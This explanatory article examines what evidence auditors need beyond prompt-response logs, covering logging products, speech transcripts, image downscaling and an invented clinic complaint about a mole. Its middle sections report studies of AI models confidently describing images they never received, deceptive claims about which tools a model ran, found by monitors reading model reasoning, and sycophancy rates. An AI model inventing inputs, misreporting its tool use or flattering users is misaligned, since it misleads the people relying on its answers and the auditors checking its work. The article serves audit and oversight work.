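# What evidence is needed to audit AI outputs beyond logs of prompts and responses

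## What does an audit of an AI output have to establish?

In an audit, someone who did not do the work examines the evidence it left and judges the work against a standard, such as an accounting rule, a contract or a clinical guideline. When an AI system produced the work, the auditor might be a compliance officer, an outside firm or a regulator. The evidence is whatever the organisation kept, which is often a log of what people asked and what the system answered.

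*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) reserves "auditing" for checks on a model before it goes into service, and calls the investigation of a past incident "forensics". In ordinary business usage, "auditing" covers both, and logs record events that have already happened.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a log in its glossary entry *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. The fullest definition in its *audit trail* entry is stricter, requiring a record sufficient to reconstruct the events around an operation from its beginning to its result. A company can easily have a log that doesn't meet this stricter definition.

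### What the log usually contains

AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a typical prompt-response log, which Amazon offers to customers who run AI models through its Bedrock service. Each entry records the time, account, region, request number, model identifier and caller's identity. It also includes the model's input and output, and the number of tokens (the fragments into which models divide text) in each.

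A Bedrock log may be a fairly full record of what reached the model, or it may hold only text, depending on settings an engineer chose long before anyone complained. Logging is off by default, and it covers only calls that arrive through one of the service's endpoints, the addresses at which software reaches a model. The customer also chooses which kinds of data to keep from text, images, video and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent content). Audio is not an option. Images, and anything larger than 100 kilobytes, go into separate storage, and the log entry holds only a pointer to them.

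Microsoft's audit log for its Copilot assistants is quite different. It records who used the assistant, when and in which application, which files the assistant opened, whether a policy blocked access to any of them, and the name and version of the model. It identifies the prompt and the answer only by message numbers. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft warns that the audit log omits the conversation text, which a separate product then tries to retrieve. An auditor who asks two companies for "the AI log" could therefore get the conversation text with no record of the files used from one company, and the reverse from the other.

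### How a multimodal system gets from a file to an answer

A multimodal system takes in or produces photographs, speech, video or scanned documents as well as text. The model is only one part of it. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALC*, a catalogue for criminal investigators of the traces that AI systems leave, that even people who think they are talking directly to a model are using a larger system built around one. *FALC* groups the surrounding software by when it runs.

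Before the model runs, software checks the incoming file, converts it into a form the model can process, and often retrieves related material from a database. It then combines these with standing instructions in a template. While the model runs, it may call tools or retrieve stored memory. Afterwards, filters may block or change the answer, and other software may convert it into another form, such as speech. In many workplaces, a person has to approve the result before the system delivers it.

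Some systems transcribe speech and give the model only the transcript, so the prompt log contains a software-generated transcript rather than the speech itself. Others use what *NYUAD at ImageEval Shared Tasks* (2026) describes as native multimodal models, such as Gemma 4, which process sound waves and video frames directly. These systems may have no transcript to log.

More than one organisation usually runs this chain. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A software company that builds a product on another company's model is a "downstream provider". A hospital, bank or law firm that buys the product is normally a deployer.

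### An invented case

In this invented case, a patient opens a clinic's app on the morning of 3 March 2026, photographs a mole on one calf and records a spoken description. The app shrinks the photo and turns the recording into text. An AI assistant, which the clinic buys from a software company, retrieves the clinic's guideline on skin changes and drafts advice. A filter checks the draft. A nurse presses "approve", and a message appears in the patient's app.

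The clinic keeps a prompt-response log. For this case it holds six lines:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 09:14:22 |
| User | clinic-app |
| Request number | 58213 |
| Model | skin-assistant |
| Text sent | Draft advice for this patient, following the clinic's guideline. Patient's message: "I have a mole on my left calf. It has got darker since Christmas. It hasn't bled." One photo attached. |
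| Text returned | Thank you for the photo. The mole has an even colour and a smooth edge. Please send another photo in four weeks, and call us straight away if it bleeds or grows. |

In April the patient complains. Another doctor has since removed the mole, and the patient insists that the recording said it *had* bled.

The words "It hasn't bled" in the log don't settle the matter, because software wrote them and the log doesn't contain the recording. The photo and the guideline are also missing. The log lists the app's own account as the user and doesn't mention the nurse. Its last line is the model's draft, which may not be the message the patient received.

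### Why practitioners say a transcript falls short

An article from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, argues that a captured prompt and answer are only "a transcript", though many teams believe they make an audit trail. In its example, an employee asks an internal assistant about executive pay, and the assistant answers accurately using data that the employee had no right to see. A reviewer who looked only for wrong answers would pass this response. The log records the question and the reply, but it doesn't show whether the system checked the employee's permissions or whether anything bypassed the check.

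The trade publication TechTarget extends this complaint to conventional audit trails. A record of users, times and approvals can miss how AI shaped a decision, because the person who signs off may be working from a summary or shortlist that software produced. For example, if software interviews a job candidate, transcribes the answers and summarizes them for a recruiter, someone should be able to find out what the candidate actually said and what the summary left out.

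Both articles rely on hypothetical examples, and neither counts how many real audits have failed for lack of better records. But the practice they criticise is common in at least one industry. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) names summarising documents and extracting information from them as the top use of generative AI among the US brokerage firms that FINRA oversees. A summary is hard to check without the original document. The report suggests that firms might store prompt and output logs, track which model version they used and when, and have people review outputs. Firms don't have to follow these suggestions, but some laws elsewhere now require companies to keep logs.

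### Six questions

An auditor may need to ask six things about an output.

1. **What did the system receive?** The EU AI Act counts as input data whatever someone provides to a system, or the system acquires directly, as the basis for its output. At the clinic that means a photograph and a recording, as well as the text made from them.

2. **What did the user get?** The patient read a message on a phone, after a filter and a nurse had each had a chance to change it. If the complaint is about harm from bad advice, that message matters more than the draft.

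3. **Which system and settings produced it?** "Skin-assistant" is a product name. The software company may have changed the model, the standing instructions or the filter several times since March. ISACA asks for the specific model, configuration and data that were live when the system answered. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, observe that such details often lie scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads.

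4. **What did the answer rest on?** The assistant may have retrieved the current guideline or an old one. It may have used the photo or ignored it, and models sometimes describe with confidence an image that they never received. Permission belongs under this question as well, as the executive-pay example shows. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for an evidence store, reports that tying an output to its particular inputs is a notably weak point in current AI audits.

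5. **Who checked it?** The nurse pressed a button. TechTarget's test is what the reviewer actually saw, and what that person accepted, edited or rejected. A nurse who saw the photo beside the draft was in a much better position than one who saw the draft alone.

6. **Can anyone trust the record?** *AuditWeave* treats this as separate from the question of what informed an answer, and rightly so. A detailed record is worth little if the clinic could have edited it after the complaint arrived, or if some entries never reached it.

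Published lists of what to record tend to cover only some of these questions. ISACA's has four items: who or what made the request, which data the system used and whether it was authorised, which controls were in force, and which versions were active. It covers the third and fourth questions well, but has no separate item for a human reviewer or for differences between what the model wrote and what the user read. TechTarget's list covers the reviewer well but has little on tampering. The lists probably differ because ISACA's author had a leak of pay data in mind and TechTarget's had a hiring decision.

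Good answers to all six questions would still not show that the advice was medically sound. A clinician has to judge that from the photo and the recording. The answers also would not prove why the assistant wrote what it did. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the audit trail they propose can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another.

### Who is able to answer

The evidence is rarely all in one place, and a party cannot report on evidence it cannot reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give an invented example in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can inspect the model and its training data, and it traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm has its logs, prompts and retrieved documents, which support a conclusion of medium confidence. A regulator who starts with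 little more than the reported outputs ends with low confidence, and learns that the provider has since updated the model. The authors say they have not yet tested their framework on a body of real investigations, so these confidence levels are only illustrative.

The division would be similar at the clinic. The clinic could keep the photo, the recording and a record of what the nurse saw. The software company knows how the filter works, but if it rents its model from a third company, only that company may know exactly which version ran on 3 March. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers of AI agents (systems that carry out chains of actions on their own) build logging that captures inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning. It also proposes that deployers configure this logging for their own setting and protect the logs from tampering.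 A deployer who doesn't ask in advance what the product can record may not find out until there is a dispute.

### One disputed output, or thousands

The patient's complaint calls for reconstruction. The auditor wants everything about request 58213, and one missing item, the recording, could decide the case.

Suppose instead that the clinic's managers have no complaint to investigate but wonder whether nurses approve drafts too readily. They can't learn this from a single case, so they need to know how many drafts the assistant wrote in a month and what share the nurses approved unchanged. They also need a dermatologist to re-examine a random sample.

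Ojewale and colleagues draw much the same contrast with two invented scenarios. In the first, a bank customer follows a chatbot's guidance towards an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need the model version, instructions and settings in use during that conversation, along with the approvals for them. In the second, a health system notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups after its clinicians begin using an AI assistant to draft visit notes. Reviewers again need the versions and settings, but they also need the rate at which clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits.

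If the dermatologist checks 200 randomly chosen cases and finds no harmful advice, the true rate of harmful advice could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In a clinic that handles 10,000 such messages a year, up to 150 messages could then result in harmful advice. This calculation assumes that every case had an equal chance of selection. That isn't true if the log misses all the calls arriving by one route, as a Bedrock log can, and the log would show no visible gap.

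Which gaps in the evidence matter therefore depends on the kind of audit. Auditors surveying thousands of outputs can still get a reliable result if a few photographs are missing, provided that the losses are random, but they cannot resolve the patient's complaint if the one recording is lost. Even a perfect reconstruction of what happened on 3 March would not tell the managers how often it happens.

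## When is a prompt-response log enough, and what can it not show?

The clinic's six-line log would be enough evidence for some complaints. Suppose a patient types a question about painkillers, with no photo or recording, and the assistant recommends five times the maximum dose on the packet. An auditor needs only the question, the answer and the packet to judge this complaint, because the advice is unacceptable however the model arrived at it.

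The painkiller case suggests a general test. A log is enough if the processes that could have produced it are all acceptable or all unacceptable. If only some are acceptable, the auditor needs more evidence.

### Faults that show in the text

A prompt-response log is usually enough to check for banned content. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, describes checks for hate speech, advice on crime and other material that the company's policies forbid. In these checks, language models judge whether another model's output broke the rules. They need only the text of a typed conversation, unless the meaning of a request depends on a picture, as in "how do I make one of these?"

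A log often shows leaked data just as clearly. If a reply to one patient contains another patient's phone number, the log is enough to prove the leak. It is weaker evidence when a reply is improper only because of who asked, as in ISACA's executive-pay example.

An auditor can also check a false statement about the public world from the log alone. OpenAI used a grading model with web access to look for factual errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The share of claims with an error was 65 per cent smaller for GPT-5's "thinking" version than for o3, the model it replaced. People who judged the same claims independently agreed with the grader 75 per cent of the time, and when staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. But this method wouldn't work on "the mole has a smooth edge", because the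 web has no information about that particular mole.

Text logs are also good for counting how often something occurs. OpenAI estimated from a random sample of responses that sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) was less common with GPT-5's faster version than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. The clinic could do the same on a small scale. A year's 10,000 messages, at about one kilobyte per entry, would take up only 10 megabytes, and anyone could search them for the word "melanoma" in seconds.

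Some counts need more than a log of prompts and responses. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2, reports that 1.6 per cent of the new model's responses in real traffic were deceptive, down from 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.1. Deception here includes false claims about which tools the model ran and what they returned. Readers generally can't detect these from the final answer alone, so OpenAI used monitors that also read the model's written reasoning.

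### One log, two possible histories

The clinic's log is not enough to resolve the mole complaint. Its last line describes a mole with "an even colour and a smooth edge". The service may have worked as intended, with the model describing a photo it had received. Or the upload may have failed and the model described a photo it never received, which would be a serious fault. Both could leave exactly the same six lines in the log.

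The words "One photo attached" are weak evidence that the model received a photo. They are part of the text that the app sent to the model, and an app may well write them when the patient taps "send", before the upload has finished.

Probability theory makes the point exact. Reading the log should change an auditor's opinion according to this rule:

odds of a missing photo after reading = odds before reading × (chance of these words without a photo ÷ chance of these words with one)

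If the words are equally likely under both histories, the fraction is 1 and the auditor has learned nothing about which one occurred. Reading the log more carefully, or hiring a better dermatologist to read it, doesn't change the fraction. The auditor needs further evidence that is more likely under one history than the other.

If models nearly always pointed out that a photo was missing, the fraction would be close to zero, and a confident description would be good evidence that the photo had arrived. So the strength of the argument depends on how often models point out a missing photo.

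### The Mirage study

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026), a Stanford University study, measured how often models describe images they were never sent. Its test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, licence plates, circuit diagrams, satellite views and paintings. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers sent each question without an image and gave no hint that one was missing.

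The study tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty. An answer that did neither counted as a mirage, the study's term for a confident description of an input the model never received. Averaged over the categories, the models produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time.

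The scoring is a little loose, since an answer that changed the subject would also count. But the answers the study reprints are hard to interpret any other way. GPT-5 wrote a chest X-ray report under the standard headings and found no acute abnormality. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro put the number of people in a crowd at exactly 98.

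The prompt's wording strongly affected how often models produced mirages. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, as testers commonly do, most models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The companies' own chat apps reported the missing image more often than the programming interfaces did, but this difference disappeared when the researchers added the words "Number of attachments: 1". The clinic's app would normally reach its model through a programming interface, and its template includes "One photo attached", so it shares two features that made mirages more common.

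One of the experiments closely resembles the clinic's case. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it to describe the user's "skin mole" and give a diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times, and did the same for four other kinds of medical image. "Normal" and no diagnosis at all were among the most common single results, but the model named a disease more often than it gave those two results combined, and melanoma was one of the diseases it named frequently. For that model at least, a reassuring description like the clinic's is somewhat less suspicious than an alarming one.

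A correct answer does not necessarily show that the model had the image. In the same study, Asadi and colleagues ran four of the models on six well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) about images and video, first with the pictures and then without them. Without pictures, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their original accuracy. The figure ranged from 60 to 99 per cent across individual benchmarks, with medical ones towards the top of that range.

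Luck accounts for only part of that. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions in the version used, so random guessing would get half of them right. But on MedXpertQA-MM, where each question has five options and random guessing would score 20 per cent, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5 per cent with the images and 44 per cent without.

The researchers trained a text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, after removing the X-rays. The model had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. On new test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. Presumably the wording of the questions and options gave away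 many of the answers, so the result is better evidence of a flaw in the benchmark than of skill in radiology. But it also means that an auditor can't take a correct answer with a persuasive explanation as proof that the system had the X-ray.

Asadi and colleagues claim that a model's accuracy and fluent explanations can't show whether it used an image. They don't claim that models never use images.

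### Do newer models still do it?

Training can reduce the problem, though the gains haven't always lasted. OpenAI runs its own version of the test by removing the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers. In August 2025, it reported that o3 had answered deceptively 87 per cent of the time and GPT-5's thinking version only 9 per cent. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with missing content and rewarded responses that acknowledged the model couldn't do the task.

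Four months later, OpenAI reported 34 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.2. When the prompt also required a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2's rate reached 89 per cent. OpenAI attributes this to the model prioritising the formatting instruction over declining to answer. Business software routinely requires strict formats because another program has to read the answer.

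The most recent broad test covers models from autumn 2026. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science, with and without the accompanying images. They counted how often a model both pointed out that the image was missing and withheld an answer.

| Model | Correct with images | Correct without images | Withheld an answer because the image was missing |
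|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |

Across all 28 models, the share in the last column averaged 9.2 per cent, with Grok the highest at 51.2 per cent. The rest were not all mirages, because the prompt asked for an answer and a model that guessed while admitting it had no image counted as having answered. Blank replies and safety refusals didn't count as admissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the questions even with the images. Still, no model reliably stopped when the evidence was missing, and the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra is very large for two models with nearly the same score.

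Longer reasoning doesn't seem to stop models from answering when they should decline. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that when important visual information is missing, reasoning models go back over the problem more often but still have limited ability to decline.

### The missing photo in numbers

Suppose the clinic handles 10,000 messages with photos in a year and 1 per cent of the uploads fail, leaving 9,900 cases with a photo and 100 without. Suppose also that the assistant writes a detailed description in 95 per cent of the cases with a photo. For the cases without one, we can use the Mirage study's figure of 60 per cent.

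The log will then contain 9,405 descriptions based on a photo and 60 written without one. If an auditor picks out one description, the chance that it was written without a photo is 60 in 9,465, or about 0.6 per cent. The auditor would have put the chance at 1 per cent before reading the entry, so reading a detailed, confident description of the patient's mole lowers the estimate only slightly.

The result depends heavily on the model, as OpenAI's best and worst figures for the GPT-5 series show. Those figures come from questions about charts, so they are only a proxy for a skin assistant's results.

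| Share of failed uploads that still get a description | Descriptions with no photo behind them | Chance that a given description has no photo behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (GPT-5 on charts) | 9 | 0.1% |
| 60% (Mirage study) | 60 | 0.6% |
| 89% (GPT-5.2 on charts, strict format) | 89 | 0.9% |

The description would be useful evidence if the model were like the one in the top row, because it would cut the chance of a missing photo to a tenth of what it was, but it would be nearly worthless if the model were like the one in the bottom row. The clinic's log names the model only as "skin-assistant", so the auditor doesn't know which row applies.

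A 0.6 per cent chance is probably small enough to ignore in the managers' survey of nurses, but people who complain are not a random sample. If patients whose photo had vanished were ten times as likely to complain, perhaps because their advice was worse, about 6 per cent of the complaints about such descriptions would involve a missing photo, and the log would not show which ones.

A simple record can show whether the image reached the model. When the software company's system passes a photo to the model, it could log the file's size and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. An entry with no file would then directly identify a failed upload. The record has to be made at this last step, because a photo can reach the clinic's server and still get lost on the way to the model.

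The token counts in Amazon's Bedrock log can help show that an image is missing, because images usually add to them. A call that lost its photo would tend to have a lower count than the calls around it. The clinic's log doesn't include token counts.

### How far the argument reaches

A fair objection is that benchmark questions are easier to guess than real cases, because people write them with a tidy answer in mind, often with a short list of options, and models may have seen some of them in training. Han and colleagues removed or rewrote questions that could be answered from the text alone. Without the images, the models they tested kept a combined 59 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in the Mirage study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models as well as different questions.

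How much a model can guess also depends on the task. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions from ten fields, with and without the images. The images raised average accuracy by only 1 percentage point on the expert medical questions of MedXpertQA-MM, but by 77 points, from 12 to 89 per cent, on questions about scanned documents. These were exploratory runs, and GPT-5.5 gave blank replies to most of the questions without images, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

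A log can sometimes be good evidence that an input reached the model. If an assistant returns the correct 12-digit number from a scanned invoice, and the number appears nowhere in the prompt, the model almost certainly received the invoice, because it is very unlikely to guess 12 digits correctly. The auditor still needs the invoice to check the number. A correct description of a mole in a photo is much weaker evidence, because most harmless moles have an even colour and a smooth edge, so a model could often describe one correctly without receiving the photo.

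The objection also affects only part of the argument. Guessability determines how often an answer given without an image is right, but whether right or wrong, such an answer looks the same in the log as one based on an image. The mirage rate for the clinic's own assistant, with its own prompts, remains unknown. Neither Phantom-0 nor any other benchmark can supply that figure, but the software company could measure it in an afternoon by resending old requests without their photos.

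A more serious limit is that a record of an image's arrival can look normal even when the image is unusable or wrong. A faulty conversion might have turned the photo completely black, or the photo might show another patient's mole. Ahmed and colleagues tested how ten openly available models handle such images. They paired each question with an all-black image, with a genuine but wrong image from the same field, and with an image from a different field. Before any extra training, the models answered as if they had the right picture in 45 to 88 per cent of these cases.

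Special training brought that down to between 3 and 18 per cent. It eliminated the errors on black images, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images from the same field, such as one chest X-ray in place of another. But it also made the model wrongly decline to answer on some good images, at rates ranging from 3.5 to 25 per cent across four training runs of the same model.

A mix-up between two patients' moles is the hardest case. To catch it, the auditor needs the photo the model received, or at least its hash, to compare with the photo on the patient's phone.

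Even with the right photo, the auditor wouldn't know whether the model had used it. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) state in *Mirage Probes* that nobody can tell from the output alone whether an answer given with an image is a mirage. They suspect that two processes can produce such an answer. The model may work from the wording of the question and ignore the picture, or it may build an internal representation of visual details that aren't there. To find out, someone has to experiment on the system, for instance by running it again without the image or by taking measurements inside the model.

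## Does the log match what the system received and what the user got?

Even if the right photo and recording reached the clinic's assistant and the model used both, the text in the log could differ from what the patient sent and from what the patient got back. The original input is the file as it first reached the system, here the photo and recording from the patient's phone. The derived input is what software made from the original, here a smaller photo and a transcript. The delivered output is the message on the patient's screen. Of these, the clinic's log contains only the transcript.

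### Speech going in

The clinic's model works only from the transcript, so if the patient said that the mole had bled and the software wrote "hasn't", the model had no way to respond to the bleeding. The log would then match exactly what the model received but be wrong about what the patient said.

A native audio model needs no transcript, so any transcript in its log comes from somewhere else. OpenAI's *Realtime*, the reference guide to its voice interface, calls this transcript a "rough guide". In the settings for the same service, OpenAI describes it as guidance "rather than precisely what the model heard", and leaves it off by default. The reason lies in the order of the steps:

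1. The caller's sound goes into a temporary store. If the developer has turned on noise reduction, a filter changes the sound at this point.
2. In the usual set-up, software detects where speech starts and stops. By default, it treats half a second of silence as the end.
3. The voice model takes in the filtered sound and produces an answer.
4. Separately, a speech-recognition model turns the sound into text. This text may arrive before or after the answer.

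Two models process the same speech and can interpret it as different words. The voice model also has the whole conversation, while the developer can give the transcriber only a short prompt. In an example insurance call from OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), the transcript read "I had otoo accident", but the voice model replied correctly about an auto accident.

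Users of Google's voice models describe the same problem. In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone said "My wifi doesn't work" and the transcript read "My wife isn't well", though the model's reply was about the wifi. Other users reported similar errors with later versions, up to Gemini Live 3.8. Another report, *Live API Input Transcription Stops After ~100 Chunks Despite Audio Processing Continuing*, describes a transcript that stopped about ten seconds into a long speech, though the model could still answer questions about everything that followed. None of these users counted how often it happened, but OpenAI's documentation confirms that the transcript and the answer come from different models, so occasional disagreement is to be expected.

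These errors can mislead an auditor in either direction. Someone who reads "My wife isn't well" followed by advice to restart the router will think the assistant was broken, when it was working properly. The opposite case is more dangerous because the log makes a serious mistake look like reasonable advice. Suppose a patient tells a native audio assistant that a mole has bled, the assistant wrongly replies that there is no hurry, and the transcriber writes "hasn't bled".

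OpenAI suggests asking the voice model itself for a transcript in a separate request. In its examples, this cost three to five times as much as ordinary transcription when the model received only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much with the full conversation. This should reduce mismatches, but the model processes the audio again, so the transcript isn't a record of the first run. The model may also use the conversation to interpret an unclear word, which makes the transcript more plausible but may not show an auditor what the speaker said. The audio is better evidence than either transcript. OpenAI lets developers retrieve the caller's audio after noise reduction and speech detection, so they can save that version with the original.

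### Speech coming out

When a voice model answers, OpenAI's service sends the developer both the audio and a transcript of it. The event that closes each response includes the transcript but omits the audio, so a developer who saves only that event can't check the transcript against the audio.

*Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a logged transcript that left out part of an assistant's response. The developer who posted it was testing OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, through Microsoft's Azure cloud, as a sales assistant for device-protection plans. On 1 June 2026, a participant in Germany asked for help choosing a plan. The assistant listed six plans and then offered to cancel the participant's subscription, giving an expiry date of "7/21" that had no basis in the conversation. The logged transcript stopped after the list, at the word "I", with no warning or error message.

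The developer saw this two or three times in about two weeks of testing but doesn't say how many conversations they tested, so nobody can calculate a rate. This is one user's report, and the thread has no recording and no reply from OpenAI.

There are similar reports, however. In *[BUG] Realtime API*, a thread that began in December 2025, a company serving car dealerships describes a call in which an older OpenAI voice model suddenly talked about a promotion at work and a late father. The caller remarked that this was odd. These words were missing from the transcript, and the company knew them only because it had recorded the call.

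The developer who started that thread had the reverse problem. Fourteen logged messages contained material such as computer code and data from a role-playing game. The developer at first assumed that callers had heard normal speech, since they didn't react to the strange content, but later mentioned that callers kept asking whether anyone could hear them, so perhaps no sound had played. Without recordings, the developer couldn't tell. A member of OpenAI's voice team asked for details by email, but no one explained the cause in the thread.

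Smaller mismatches may matter more because they are easier to miss. In an earlier thread, *Issue with Mismatch Between Realtime Audio and Transcription Text*, a user reports that a Japanese-language assistant said "111,000 yen" where the transcript had 11,000, and that the mistake recurred every time. An auditor comparing the transcript with the price list would have found nothing wrong, since the written figure was the intended one.

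Even when the software works correctly, the log can differ from what a caller heard if the caller interrupts. OpenAI's service generates speech faster than it plays. When a caller interrupts, the app can tell the service to discard the unplayed sound, and the service then deletes its transcript of that answer. A log that saved the text before the deletion may include a warning the caller never heard, while one copied from the conversation history afterwards may lack words the caller did hear. To establish what reached the caller, an auditor needs a recording of the sound at the caller's end of the system and a record of where playback stopped.

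### Images and scans

Most services limit the size of the images their models process, and many shrink larger ones automatically. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out what several services do to a 12-megapixel photo (4,000 by 3,000 pixels), a common size for a phone camera. The table adds the "low" setting described in OpenAI's guide to image inputs. Its last column assumes that the photo's long side covers 20 centimetres of the patient's leg, so a 6-millimetre mole is 120 pixels wide in the original.

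| Service and setting | Image the model receives | Width of the mole |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default on recent models | 4,000 × 3,000 | 120 pixels |
| Gemini, default | about 2,300 on the long side (estimate) | 69 pixels |
| Claude, newer models | 2,212 × 1,659 | 66 pixels |
| OpenAI, "high" | 1,824 × 1,368 | 55 pixels |
| Claude, older models | 1,270 × 952 | 38 pixels |
| OpenAI, "low" | 512 × 384 | 15 pixels |

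A notch half a millimetre deep in the mole's edge would be ten pixels deep in the original photo but just over one pixel deep at the "low" setting. The clinic's assistant described "a smooth edge", but the edge may only look smooth in the smaller picture. The clinic's app also shrinks the photo before sending it, so the model may have received less detail than any row of the table suggests.

Vohra and Xu tested how shrinking images affects models' ability to read text in them. They printed random five-character codes in ten font sizes on blank images of four different sizes, and asked seven models to read them. On the smallest images, every model could read letters 6 pixels tall or smaller at least half the time. On images of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 12 pixels tall and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 13.

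The researchers then asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos. Cutting each photo into as many as nine overlapping tiles to preserve more detail raised accuracy by 11 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. Every question included the option that the image didn't show enough detail. When the detail was lost, both companies' models chose this option about half the time, but the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43 to 48 per cent of these cases, compared with 5 to 9 per cent for Claude. A log of such an answer would not show that the shrinking caused the error.

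Pola got a similar result in *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, which reports a 1,730-question test run for OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models. GPT-5.5 answered 79.0 per cent correctly at the automatic image-detail setting and 65.2 per cent at "low". The two Gemini models tested lost only 2 to 3 points, probably because Google's low setting keeps more of the image.

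Shrinking images slightly often does no harm. In *MM-OptBench* (2026), a set of 780 optimisation problems with images, three models averaged 16.1 per cent at full size and 16.8 per cent when the images were at 80 per cent of their original width and height. Accuracy fell to 2.4 per cent only when the images were at 20 per cent. The effect also depends on the type of detail. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested how well models recognise the properties of printed text. At a quarter of the original scale, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did no better than chance at judging font size, but models still identified colour correctly more than 97 per cent of the time. None of these studies tested skin photos, but if the same pattern holds for them, "an even colour" is a safer statement than "a smooth edge" when the picture is small.

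Shrinking a scanned page doesn't always make it much harder for a model to read. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, which makes an image of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Neither side exceeds the maximum length, but the page uses too many tokens, so older Claude models shrink it to 924 by 1,307, or about 112 dots per inch. In *FinDocMRE* (2026), a benchmark of financial documents, the stronger models became more accurate as resolution rose from 60 to 110 dots per inch and gained little beyond that. This conversion therefore probably has little effect on how accurately a model reads ordinary print, though it might cause errors with footnotes in small type.

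An auditor needs to know the model version as well as the image setting, because the same setting can mean different things on different models. OpenAI's "auto" setting reduces images to the "high" size on GPT-5.4 but keeps them close to full size on GPT-5.5 and later models. A company using "auto" that upgraded from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would have changed the images its model receives, even if it didn't change its own software.

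The model also lacks some information in the original file. OpenAI's models don't process file names or metadata, the details that a camera stores with a photo, such as the date. An auditor who opens the clinic's original might see that the photo was two years old and wonder why the assistant didn't mention it, but the assistant had no access to the date.

Compression can remove detail without changing an image's dimensions. JPEG, a common format for phone photos, saves space by storing fine texture less precisely, and saving the file again at lower quality loses more detail. Text recognition, which turns a picture of a page into characters, can discard nearly everything except the words. If someone has crossed out a clause in a contract by hand, the recognised text may include the clause as if it still applied. A log containing that text would match what the model received, but the auditor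 would need the scan to see that the clause had been crossed out.

PDFs are harder still, because the provider may do the conversion. Anthropic turns PDF pages into images on its own servers, at dimensions the customer doesn't control. A customer who keeps the PDF has the original but not the images made from it. The customer can avoid this problem by turning the pages into images before sending them.

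### Video

Video loses far more than photos do. A ten-minute recording at 30 frames a second contains 18,000 frames. Google's Gemini models sample one frame a second by default, which leaves 600 and discards almost 97 per cent. An event shorter than a second can fall between the sampled frames. If a shop's camera records someone slipping an item into a pocket in half a second, there is a 50 per cent chance that the model receives no frame of it.

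*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such events with 1,000 short questions about 1,000 videos. Each answer depends on something brief, such as a ball changing direction. In a sample of 300 questions, about 88 per cent of the key events lasted a second or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9 per cent of all the questions correctly when the video was sampled at one frame a second, and 38.3 per cent at five. People answered 84 per cent of a sample of the questions correctly.

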